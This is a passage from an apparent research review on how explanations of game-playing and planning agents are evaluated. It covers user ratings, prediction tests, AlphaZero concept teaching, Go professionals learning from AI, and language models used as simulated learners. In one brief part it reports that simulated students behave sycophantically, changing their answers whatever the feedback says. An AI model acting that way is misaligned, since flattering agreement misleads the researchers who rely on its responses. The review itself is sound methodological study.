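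For each of five routing scenarios, 82 people rated these written answers, a map, and a picture of the search tree. They rated whether each explanation was understandable, satisfying and complete, and whether it helped them assess the program's reliability. The written answers got the highest average ratings on all four criteria, both from people who knew tree search and from people who did not. An and colleagues conclude that their system notably improves comprehension, but they measured comprehension only by asking people whether they understood.

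One of their sample answers would make a good test. It states that a passenger may be late, that the delay averages about 23 minutes, and that the vehicle misses the desired time in about 10 percent of cases. Presumably the 23 minutes is an average over the late trips only. Some readers might expect every trip to be 23 minutes late and reject a good plan. Asking readers how many of the next 100 such passengers would arrive on time would show who had understood.

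Such a test can be simple. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, people who asked why a task had failed saw a map with an explanation of the unmet conditions, then had to predict what would happen on a second map. They answered significantly more questions correctly with the proposed explanations than with the simpler comparison explanations. The study also collected ratings, which can complement the test results.

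More recent systems use language models to give more flexible answers, but their developers have tested the answers' fidelity rather than their effect on readers. In *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, An, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a language model to the temporal-logic approach so that users could ask questions in their own words. They evaluated the answers for accuracy and factual consistency.

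Lu and colleagues, whose language model answers questions from the recorded search tree, dropped the logical formulas and have not tested readers either. Their model must first identify which position and action a question is about, and it identified the right action for 15 of 21 questions about a game of crossing slippery ice. Checking an answer's numbers against the search tree would not reveal a mistake at this step, because the numbers can all be correct even when the answer is about the wrong position or action.

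Kowalski and colleagues likewise offer worked examples but no user study, and they find their own template texts repetitive and too technical. Language models may well fix the style, which would probably raise ratings, but a smoother text with the same content might not teach anyone more about the game.

### Contrasts and causal graphs

People might like a shorter explanation more and find it easier to use. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) shortens explanations by answering "Why did you do this instead of that?" The agents choose actions from a goal-plan tree, which divides a goal into smaller goals and alternative ways of reaching them. An explanation consists of the agent's goals and preferences and the conditions that held.

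Suppose an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague called Ann was not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the method removes whatever the two alternatives have in common, which leaves only two parts: the agent had its own card, and it prefers using that one.

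Winikoff showed participants three scenarios each for a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Afterwards, everyone compared the two forms side by side. The 104 people in the analysis preferred the contrastive form in two scenarios and the full form in two others, and had no clear preference in the last two. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation made the comparison with flipping the pancake by throwing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped, which people may have wanted to know.

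Trust ratings followed a more consistent pattern. The group with contrastive explanations trusted both machines more than the group with full explanations did, with median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. Unexpectedly, in two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less sure that the machine had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. Participants preferred full explanations to contrastive ones in those same two scenarios.

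Lower confidence can be a good outcome, since a good explanation of a bad decision should make people doubt it. But the study did not test whether people could tell good decisions from bad ones or predict what the machines would do next. It measured understanding with one self-rating per scenario, and the two kinds of explanation differed significantly in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.04), which could easily be due to chance with that many comparisons.

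Ratings can also be unstable. Winikoff measured trust in each machine with both single questions and a longer questionnaire. Of the 131 participants who passed the attention checks, he excluded 27 because their two measurements differed by at least 2 points on a 10-point scale. If about a fifth of attentive participants answer inconsistently, small differences between groups are somewhat suspect.

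*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) measured fidelity, ratings and effect in one project. The system watches an agent play, estimates how a change in one quantity affects another, and draws the results as a graph with arrows. In MicroRTS, a small war game, one arrow might show that more barracks lead to more long-range soldiers, and another that more long-range soldiers lead to fewer heavy enemy soldiers. A player can follow the two arrows to see why the agent builds barracks.

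The researchers measured fidelity by using the graphs to predict agents' actions automatically. In a simplified version of MicroRTS, the predictions were right 86.0 percent of the time, compared with 80.3 percent for a decision tree. In the much simpler task of balancing a pole, the decision tree did slightly better. The researchers stress that the graphs describe the agent's behaviour and do not reveal its internal reasoning.

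Eight people with at least seven years' experience of strategy games then used the system and rated most aspects of it above 4 out of 5 on average. They also predicted what would happen a few steps later, and got 8 out of 8 questions right with the graph, compared with 4 out of 8 without it. When they didn't have the graph, they could look back at earlier positions and see which features had influenced the agent.

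All three results agree, which is encouraging, but they don't all concern the same explanations. The graphs in the fidelity test used the game's original features, while the experts saw graphs of summary counts, such as the number of soldiers of each type, so the 86 percent figure doesn't apply to the explanations the experts read. Zhang and colleagues also point out that eight people are too few for a statistical comparison. These experts, too, could see the explanation when they made their predictions. One expert at first thought two arrows pointing in opposite directions were a contradiction, and needed help to see that they represented a trade-off.

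### What ratings are good for

Ratings are popular for practical reasons. A questionnaire with a few statements and five options for each takes minutes to write and works for almost any system, while testing users' predictions requires finding suitable positions, establishing the right answers and ruling out guessing. Ratings can also reveal problems that don't show up in test scores, such as a confusing layout. Early in development, it makes sense to ask 20 people which of nine templates they can read before testing the best two properly.

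Ratings may also help to predict whether people will use a tool. Tambwekar and Gombolay based most of their survey on the technology acceptance model, a standard questionnaire about usefulness and ease of use, because its results correlate strongly with whether people adopt a technology. Decision trees can't improve dispatchers' predictions if the dispatchers hate them and never open them. Many readers in the study of student dropouts skipped the explanations, so they couldn't learn from them. A slightly less effective text might do more good overall if more people read it.

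*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people's sense that a system is explainable correlated strongly with their trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy. An explanation that people like can therefore persuade them to adopt a tool without helping them notice when it fails.

Sometimes the explanations people rate as more helpful do help them more. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, collected 1,200 explanations of how to get from one place to another on 24 maps. A computer model scored each explanation by how efficiently and reliably a simulated traveller could follow it. In four experiments, people judged the higher-scoring explanations to be more helpful and found their way better with them. Perhaps the ratings matched the effects because readers of directions can imagine following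 each step and notice where they would get lost. Readers would find it much harder to notice what is missing from an explanation of a strategy they don't yet know.

If this is right, ratings should be more informative when the raters already know the subject. *Beyond Satisfaction* cites evidence that experts' opinions are better guides than novices'. This matters for systems such as the one in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026), which explains routes found by tree search to specialists who know the field but not the algorithm. Beginners' ratings may be misleading as well as uninformed, because useful explanations can feel unpleasant. In the 124-person study of the tank game, the groups with reward bars wrote better descriptions of the agent but found the task more mentally demanding.

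Satisfaction can also be worth having for its own sake. A passenger who asks why the nearest bus isn't coming may not want to plan routes or predict the next assignment. They want a reason they can follow and accept, and asking them whether they got one is a sensible way to find out. But the reason should also be true, and ratings alone can't establish that. The explanation that Sironi and colleagues wrote to deceive people still received moderately good ratings.

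## Which decisions to show, and how much of the search

Most of the experiments so far compared different explanations of the same decisions. A teacher also has to choose which decisions to explain, and that choice can change what people learn even when the wording stays the same. Suppose a chess program explains a move with the sentence "This attacks two pieces at once." A beginner has little reason to remember the sentence if ten other moves also win, but can see what the double attack achieves if every other move loses.

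*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a framework with separate parts for choosing situations and presenting them. Silva and colleagues chose their one curling position by hand. Nobody can look through thousands of an agent's games by hand, so several researchers have used programs to choose situations.

### Moments where the choice matters

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, describe a program that watches an agent play and cuts a short video from its games, like the reels that sports scouts use. It looks for situations in which the choice of action makes a large difference. The importance of a situation $s$ is

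$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the future reward that the agent expects after taking action $a$. Their example is a driver who can turn at this street or the next one and arrive at about the same time, but who loses a lot of time by missing a highway exit. If the two streets lead to arrival after 20 or 21 minutes, the importance is 1. If missing the exit turns 20 minutes into 45, it is 25.

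In Amir and Amir's experiment, the program picked the five most important moments from 50 simulated games of Pac-Man and showed each in a 40-step clip that ended ten steps after it. These moments may all be narrow escapes from the same kind of trap, so the researchers also tested a version that favours variety. It compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces it only if the new moment is more important.

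People watched summaries of agents that differed in skill and chose one agent to play for them. They picked the better agent significantly more often with these summaries than with random clips or clips from the start of play, and the version that favours variety improved their choices further. This is good evidence that the selection of clips matters, since none of the clips had commentary. But participants did not have to predict a move or play well themselves.

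The formula would work badly for teaching chess. Amir and Amir acknowledge that it is sensitive to the number of possible actions. A chess position typically has about 35 legal moves, and at least one usually gives away something valuable, so nearly every position would look important. If the three most relevant moves have values of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.05, the importance is 0.55, although the choice between the two sensible moves hardly matters. Subtracting the value of the wrong move that a beginner is most likely to play would probably work better.

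The formula also relies on the agent's own estimates. An agent that doesn't recognise a danger will give all its actions similar values, so the moment will seem unimportant. The summary may then leave out a moment that someone supervising the agent would want to see.

Which decisions to show depends on the purpose. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may behave alike in the situations that both rate as important, even if one is much better overall. Separate summaries of the agents would then give little help to a person choosing between them, so the paper selects situations in which the agents disagree.

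Even when clips are well chosen, viewers have to find the pattern themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model read a written log of 50 episodes and write a summary of the agent's strategy. In a user study, people preferred these summaries to videos from the version of Highlights that favours variety, and identified agents from them at least as well. The summaries differed from the videos in material as well as form, because the model had read all 50 episodes while viewers saw only a few clips. The researchers could test which difference mattered by having the model describe only the clips in the videos.

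### Nine puzzles and their order

Lelis and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the choice of material, because their participants received no explanations. They used a type of puzzle from the video game *The Witness* in which the player draws a line through a grid, from a starting point to an exit, so that no region contains both black and white squares. Players are never told this rule and have to work it out from the puzzles, so a badly chosen sequence can leave them with no idea what to do.

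The researchers guessed that a program's own learning might reveal a good sequence for people. Their program searches a tree of partial lines and always continues from the one with the lowest value of $d/\pi$, where $d$ is the number of steps so far and $\pi$ is the probability that a neural network assigns to those steps. A line of four steps with probability 0.5 has a value of 8, so the program continues from it before a line of two steps with probability 0.1, which has a value of 20.

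The network starts out knowing nothing. Training then goes as follows:

1. The program attempts every unsolved puzzle but may examine only one position in each.
2. If it solves none, it doubles this limit and tries again.
3. If it solves some, it trains the network on all the puzzles solved so far and resets the limit to one.
4. It repeats these steps until it has solved everything.

Puzzles the program solves early count as easy. Lelis and colleagues ran this procedure 100 times on 2,360 generated puzzles and nine from the game, then averaged the results. The program put the game's nine puzzles in exactly the designer's order, which a random ordering would have a 1 in 362,880 chance of doing.

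The user study randomly assigned 685 people who had never played the game to one of five sequences of nine puzzles. Three sequences used the game's puzzles in original, random or reverse order. The fourth was a random selection from the whole collection. The fifth was the program's selection, spaced evenly from its easiest puzzle to its hardest. Everyone who finished then faced three test puzzles.

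| Sequence | Quit before the test | Test puzzles solved (out of 3) | Attempts per test puzzle | Solved, counting those who quit as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game's order | 39% | 2.08 | 3.95 | 1.27 |
| Game's puzzles, random order | 50% | 1.92 | 3.76 | 0.96 |
| Game's puzzles, reverse order | 63% | 1.72 | 4.13 | 0.64 |
| Random selection | 63% | 2.09 | 3.30 | 0.77 |
| Program's selection | 48% | 2.03 | 2.26 | 1.06 |

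The number of test puzzles solved did not differ significantly between the groups, but this column is misleading on its own because it covers only the 321 people who stayed. A frustrating sequence may drive away weaker solvers and leave stronger ones, which could be why random selection appears to do so well. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows how much the results change when the people who quit are included. This correction is harsh because it counts them as solving none, though some could presumably have solved a test puzzle.

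The first three groups had the same nine puzzles in different orders. The clearest result is that significantly more people quit with the reverse order than with the game's order. The random order fell in between and did not differ significantly from the game's order.

The program's selection taught something that the game's nine puzzles did not. People who had practised on it needed significantly fewer attempts in the test, although they had backtracked more than twice as often during practice as people with the game's order. Its last puzzle required them to separate squares of the same colour, a rare requirement that also appeared in the first test puzzle. They averaged 4.9 attempts on that test puzzle, compared with 7.4 for people who had practised in the game's order. Practice on the rare requirement is probably not the whole reason for their advantage. If the averages cover all three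 test puzzles equally, the group also needed only about 0.9 attempts on each of the other two, against 2.2. (The researchers counted an attempt when someone cleared the line to start again, so a person could solve a puzzle with none.)

### AlphaZero's concepts and four grandmasters

The designer of *The Witness* already knew what players had to learn. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) first looked for chess ideas that no human teacher had identified, then for positions that would teach those ideas.

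They define a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's neural network. When the network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, $z$. A concept is another list, $v$, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find $v$, the researchers take a line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers and a worse line from the same search tree. They then solve

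$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ comes from step $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ from step $t$ of the worse one. The concept must be at least as present in the preferred line at every step. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality runs the other way. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of the entries, keeps most of them at zero, so the concept stays simple. (Read literally, a list of zeros would satisfy the condition, so the method needs some margin between the two sides.)

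Schut and colleagues looked for advanced ideas in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. Many of the resulting concepts were still useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters.

The first filter was teachability. For each concept, they found other positions in which it explained AlphaZero's preferred line. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It learned much more this way than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

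The second filter was novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in the network's response to human grandmasters' games, and again using AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original concepts passed both filters. A concept could pass because strong players know the idea but rarely use it, so "novel" here means absent from the grandmasters' games rather than unknown to people.

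The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles from three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
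|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour seems pointless until several moves later, when AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works because the pawn move weakened the black king's position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones after it.

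The overall gain is probably not due only to which puzzles ended up in which test. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the two tests at random, and a simple comparison of 13 out of 52 with 24 out of 51 gives a p-value of about 0.02. But the evidence is weaker than the paper's figures suggest. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two, and with that pattern and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.3.

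The cause of the gain is much less clear. After a dozen difficult puzzles, a grandmaster knows that the obvious move is usually wrong and may spend longer on unusual ones. The researchers acknowledge that the lesson may have primed players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They argue that players at this level do so anyway, which is plausible, but they can't test this because nobody took both tests without the lesson. Grandmaster 1 presumably also had some bad luck on the first test. That would help explain why this player gained the most, but not why the total rose, since the researchers didn't recruit players for their low scores.

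Unlike the network students, the grandmasters had no comparison group. As with the networks, some human players could have studied AlphaZero's lines in random positions before taking the same final test. Because so few world champions are available, each grandmaster could instead be tested before and after studying, on a colleague's concepts as well as their own. The four had different sets of concepts, so this would need more puzzles but no more people. If scores rose equally on taught and untaught concepts, the grandmasters would have learned to expect surprises. If scores rose only on the taught concepts, practice and priming would be unlikely explanations.

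The study shows that even the best players in the world can agree with AlphaZero more on new positions after a short lesson without words. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept, which seems right. They tested a few top players rather than a larger, less expert group because they suspected that only top players could absorb such ideas, so the results give little evidence about whether the same positions would help an ordinary club player.

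### Moves alone, or moves with evaluations

The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's planned lines as well as its moves. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) used the history of Go to study whether seeing more of the search helps people learn.

AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. For the next year and a half, professionals could study its games but not its calculations, and they often argued about why it had made a move. In October 2017, the open-source program Leela Zero appeared, and tools based on such programs soon followed. These showed several candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each one, and the replies the program expected. Players could also try their own move and see how much it lowered their estimated chance of winning.

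Shin and colleagues collected about 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals had played against each other between 2014 and 2020. For each one, they had Leela Zero choose its own move in the same position and computed

$$\Delta = V(\text{program's move}) - V(\text{player's move})$$

where $V$ is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning after the move. If the program's move leads to 54 percent and the player's to 51, the gap is 3 points. The average over all moves was 3.49.

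The gap hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory but fell markedly after the open-source programs arrived, mostly in the first 50 moves of a game. Shin and colleagues infer that professionals learned from seeing the programs' reasoning rather than the moves alone.

Many other things might have changed after 2017, so the researchers also used South Korea's compulsory military service as a comparison. Players in the army could enter at most one tournament a month and had little access to AI programs. Comparing how the gap changed for soldiers and for other players removes any trend that affected both groups equally. After October 2017, players with access improved by 0.278 points per move more than the soldiers did (standard error 0.094). Between the two events, the difference was only 0.076 (standard error 0.133), which could easily be chance. A check on players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's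 victory, found no significant effect of military service itself.

This is a clever use of history, but the contrast between the two periods is uncertain. The estimates differ by about 0.2 points, with an uncertainty of roughly 0.16 if they are treated as independent. The data therefore support an improvement after 2017 much more strongly than a larger improvement than in the AlphaGo period.

The second period also gave players more examples of AI play. DeepMind had published 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself, but only in May 2017, five months before the first period ended. With Leela Zero, players could ask for the best move in any position, including positions from games they had lost, as often as they liked. Even a version that showed only its moves would have given them far more examples, chosen to fit their own weaknesses. The study can't separate this benefit from that of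 seeing evaluations. The comparison with soldiers doesn't help, because the soldiers missed the evaluations, the extra examples and the discussions with colleagues who had both.

It is also unclear how much the players understood. The improvement came mostly in the opening, where positions recur from game to game and a professional can memorise the program's preferred moves. There was no visible improvement between moves 51 and 140, where positions are less familiar. The measure would not distinguish memorisation from understanding, because it gives a good score to any move that Leela Zero rates highly. Even copied moves score well, though copying requires no learning. In a separate analysis, Shin and colleagues examined a 13-year-old professional who admitted to using an AI during an online match, and found an average gap of 1.02 in that match and 2.35 in the player's others. Memorising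 openings does involve learning, but of a narrower kind than learning how the program evaluates positions.

An experiment with three groups of players could settle much of this. Two groups would see the same positions and moves, but only one of them would also see the win estimates and expected replies. The third group would choose its own positions and see only the moves. All three would then play on from unfamiliar middle-game positions, where memorised openings don't help.

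### Letting learners choose

Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, did test the effect of choosing, though with simulated robots instead of Go. One robot put out fires and rescued patients in a fixed order of priority, one drove through certain doors, and one sorted waste from a conveyor belt. Twenty-four people each learned about all three, using a different method for each robot:

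- Direct: an algorithm chose all the examples.
- Custom: the learner set up a situation and asked what the robot would do.
- Hybrid: the learner divided their examples between the two.

Every method had a budget of 25 examples, each showing a situation and the robot's action in it.

In the hybrid method, a tree search picked the algorithm's examples. It planned a sequence of lessons by predicting how each example would change the learner's beliefs, looking for sequences that should bring the learner's predictions as close as possible to the robot's real behaviour. The program assumed that a learner starts with several theories about the robot and drops those that an example contradicts. Suppose a learner finds three theories equally likely: the robot does the nearest task first, it rescues patients first, or it puts out fires first. An example in which it drives past a nearby patient to reach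 a distant fire leaves only the third. If the fire had been the nearest task, two theories would have remained.

After each robot, participants answered 20 multiple-choice questions about its next action and ranked its objectives. They averaged 75 percent on the multiple-choice questions. The hybrid method led to higher scores than the direct method for all three robots, and the custom method did about as well as the hybrid. But the differences among the three methods were not statistically significant for predictions (p = 0.17) or objectives (p = 0.22). Only participants' opinions of the experience differed significantly, and barely so (p = 0.049).

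The largest difference was for the waste-sorting robot, where people averaged 90 percent with the hybrid method and 68 percent with the direct one. Only eight people used each method with each robot, and this was the most favourable of several comparisons, so the result needs checking in a larger study before it can be relied on. The hybrid and direct methods also used different algorithms to choose examples, so better examples could have produced the gap even if letting people choose made no difference. The custom method avoids that problem, and its good scores suggest that people may be able to find informative examples about as well as the algorithm could.

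One participant wrote that custom examples made it possible to test a hypothesis about the robot's priorities. The main reason to let people choose examples is that no algorithm can identify exactly what confuses them. The main drawback is that people can't ask about something that hasn't occurred to them. Many participants found the door robot the hardest to understand, although it had the fewest possible situations, perhaps because it sometimes drove backwards. Someone who assumes that robots drive forwards might never set up a situation that reveals this.

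Choosing examples might also help by keeping people attentive, whichever examples they pick. Researchers could test this by giving each new participant the same examples that an earlier participant chose, in the same order. If both groups did equally well on the questions, the benefit would come from the examples themselves, and a program could reuse them for everyone. If the earlier participants did better, choosing would have helped them in a way that a fixed set of examples could not.

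## Language models in place of human learners

Qian and Unhelkar's study, like many studies of explanations, was too small to answer its question. Several groups now use stand-in learners, which are language models or other programs that take the test in place of human participants. A language model can take the test thousands of times at little cost, so researchers can compare dozens of explanations under many conditions.

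In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained programs on the information participants would see so that researchers could discard unpromising explanations before recruiting anyone. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* used language models to predict answers to changed questions, because each explanation requires several predictions and human participants are expensive.

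Most of this work is about explaining language models and other text-processing programs, not tree search. It is of little help in explaining a chess move, but a language model used in place of chess students could have the same problems.

Suppose a language model reads the curling justification and then picks better shots. A researcher who concludes that people would also learn from it needs four premises:

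1. The stand-in uses the explanation.
2. It lacks the knowledge that people lack.
3. It makes mistakes where people make them.
4. It ranks explanations as people do, by how much they help.

Picking the best of several explanations requires only the fourth premise. But researchers can check that premise directly only for explanations they have already tested on people, and for those they don't need a stand-in. For a new explanation, they have to rely on the other three premises or hope that agreement in old studies carries over.

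### Predictions without the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tests the first premise. It repeats and extends the method of *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models to compare explanations of text classifiers, which might label film reviews as positive or negative, or biographies by occupation. The language model reads 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, usually with explanations, and then predicts the outputs for 20 new texts. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier is wrong on about half of the texts, so always giving the true label would score about 0.5.

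In another version, the researchers gave the stand-in only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no examples or explanations. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even if it matched the classifier on the half of the texts that the classifier got right, it must also have matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors, since $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. Perhaps some texts mislead both programs in the same way, or have the wrong label in the dataset.

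Explanations raised scores only slightly. The most helpful kind, which described patterns inside the classifier with lists of typical words, usually added one to three points. Predictions from any two versions of the test, including the one with only class names, agreed 77 to 90 percent of the time. The quality of the word lists also seemed to matter little. For the class "dentist", one method listed words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class. Both methods averaged 0.712 on the set of occupations that included dentists.

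On film reviews, the language models' answers depended little on the classifier's. When given only the class names, the models gave the true label more than 90 percent of the time but matched the classifier on only about half of the reviews. Telling them to reproduce the classifier's answer even if they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

The explanations may have contained little useful information, so these results don't prove that the stand-ins ignored them. The clearest gains came from texts whose emotions are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a stand-in can't easily work out the answer alone. The four stand-ins were small models that did not reason before answering, and one did worse with explanations than without. Much stronger models might follow an explanation more closely, but they would also solve the task better without it.

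*ConSim* had already tried to block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* shows that this creates another shortcut. The researchers wrote an explanation that revealed only which class each label stood for. It scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the best real explanation method, although it contained no information about how the classifier works.

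They recommend including this trivial explanation as a comparison whenever the labels are hidden. They also recommend more texts that the classifier gets wrong, several different stand-ins for human learners, enough repetitions for stable results, and tasks that are new or difficult. For a chess program, the trivial comparison would be a text that states the move without giving a reason.

A language model standing in for a learner can respond to feedback and still ignore its content. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) gave simulated students feedback that addressed their misconception, addressed a different one, or only told them they were wrong. The students corrected their answers at similarly high rates in all three cases. Someone who tested a tutor on these students would wrongly conclude that addressing a student's misconception helps no more than saying the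 answer is wrong.

### Large gains from missing facts

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports much larger gains. Three language models answered questions about short passages and explained their answers. A fourth model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages, with and without the explanations. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions and no human participants.

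The study compared the models' own written reasons with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the passage that most influenced an answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions. The ranges cover the three models.

| Explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
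| Most influential sentence, quoted | 10 to 17 |
| The same sentence with its most influential word | 8 to 9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | about 2 |
| Most influential word alone | −1 to 1 |

GPT-5-mini clearly used the step-by-step reasoning, but it may have done so mainly to learn about the passage. The printed instructions give it the questions and the first answer, but not the passage. In one example, it had to predict the model's answer to a question about when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. Without an explanation, it guessed 1890. With an explanation that mentioned the passage contains no such office, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

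Another experiment in the study supports this interpretation. Giving GPT-5-mini reasoning from Llama raised its accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore did not depend on the reasoning coming from the model being predicted. A person who could see the passage would already have most of those facts, and might gain much less.

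Another odd result is that adding one word to the quoted sentence reduced the gain, by almost half for two of the three models, even though the longer explanation still contained the whole sentence. One extra word seems unlikely to reduce a human reader's gain that much, so the ranking may partly reflect how GPT-5-mini responds to wording.

### Knowing too much

In the curling experiment, people who saw only the shot did badly on the test. A language model was probably trained on text about guards and might get all four questions right without any justification, which would leave no room for improvement. Researchers can tell it to act like a beginner, but it still has knowledge a beginner lacks.

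*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines how language models fail to simulate learners. In the data, teachers practised on simulated pupils, each with a written profile of what the pupil knew and misunderstood. The researchers studied 130 conversations in which a pupil departed from its profile. In two of the three lessons, more than half of the departures involved knowledge or methods the pupil should not have had.

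The researchers then took cases from the lesson on subtraction and asked the model the teacher's question again. The model departed from the profile in 61.7 percent of cases when the question came alone, and in 88.3 percent when it followed the original conversation. This suggests that a test with isolated questions can make a simulated beginner look more convincing than it would be in a long lesson. The percentages don't show how often simulated pupils fail in general, because the researchers chose cases that had already gone wrong once.

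Better models may solve part of this problem. Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally repeated the failures less often, although more reasoning before each answer made one model slightly worse in conversations. *The Imperfect Learner* (2025) reports that stronger models can act as if they don't know particular facts, while a small model struggled to.

*HACHIMI-II* (2026) has the model predict, as an observer, what a particular learner will answer next, instead of pretending to be that learner. On three datasets, the resulting spread of students' scores was 2.4 to 8.4 times closer to the real one than with the best alternative method. Prediction seems more promising than pretending, because a good teacher can often predict a beginner's mistake without forgetting the right answer.

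A stand-in can also predict the system too well to represent a human learner. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a stand-in with the same architecture as the model it has to predict. The two models may process text in similar ways, so the stand-in might anticipate quirks that would surprise a person.

### People and model judges on the same questions

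*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* is especially useful for the third premise because both people and language models made predictions. Participants saw a language model's yes-or-no answer to a question and predicted its answer to a changed version, first without the model's explanation and then with it. For example, the model had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. Participants predicted whether it would say they could if someone altered them to match the size, shape and weight of real pins.

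The 28 human participants, all students, predicted correctly 61.4 percent of the time without explanations and 63.4 percent with them. With about 700 predictions in each phase, this difference could easily be due to chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

The two language models that served as judges seemed to benefit far more than people did, but the paper scored them differently. People always had to choose yes or no, while a judge could decline to guess, and declining counted as a wrong answer. Much of the judges' improvement came from declining less often. The table covers explanations written by GPT-4, the only ones that people saw, and averages the judges' results over all question types. The last column, which is not in the paper, counts each declined answer as half right, the expected score for a random guess.

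| Predictor | Answered without explanation | Answered with explanation | Gain in points, refusals wrong | Gain in points, refusals half right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| Weaker judge (GPT-3.5) | 53% | 84% | 30 | 15 |
| Stronger judge (GPT-4.1) | 65% | 82% | 17 | 9 |

The fairer scoring halves the judges' gains, but the gains are still several times larger than people's. Forcing the judges to guess would probably reduce the gains further, because the judges skipped more questions when they had no explanations, and they may do better than chance on the questions they skipped. The comparison with people is rough, since people answered only a subset of the questions.

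A researcher who used only the judges would have reported a large benefit. The people in the study became much more confident but hardly more accurate, which is closer to a reason for concern than a benefit.

The judges' predictions also differed from people's on individual questions. The weaker judge agreed with people about 60 percent of the time and the stronger one about 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Agreement was lowest on changed questions that reversed an assumption, like the one about the altered Oscars. On those, the weaker judge matched people 35 percent of the time without explanations and 30 percent with them.

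*Do Models Explain Themselves?* had found much better agreement. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.49 against 0.50 on questions from the same source). But its human participants had strict instructions to judge what an explanation logically implied. Language models may substitute well for people who apply a definition, but less well for people who guess in their own way.

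Using a language model in place of people can also introduce new errors. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) ran the same experiment with people and with GPT-4o. GPT-4o did not show the same biases as people and showed others instead, so the two versions led to different findings.

### The same ranking from different scores

A stand-in that scores far higher than people could still put explanations in the right order. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition under which this must happen. Let $\mu_i$ be people's average score with explanation $i$, and let $\epsilon_i$ be the amount by which the stand-in's average differs from it. The stand-in puts explanations $i$ and $j$ in the same order as people if

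$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

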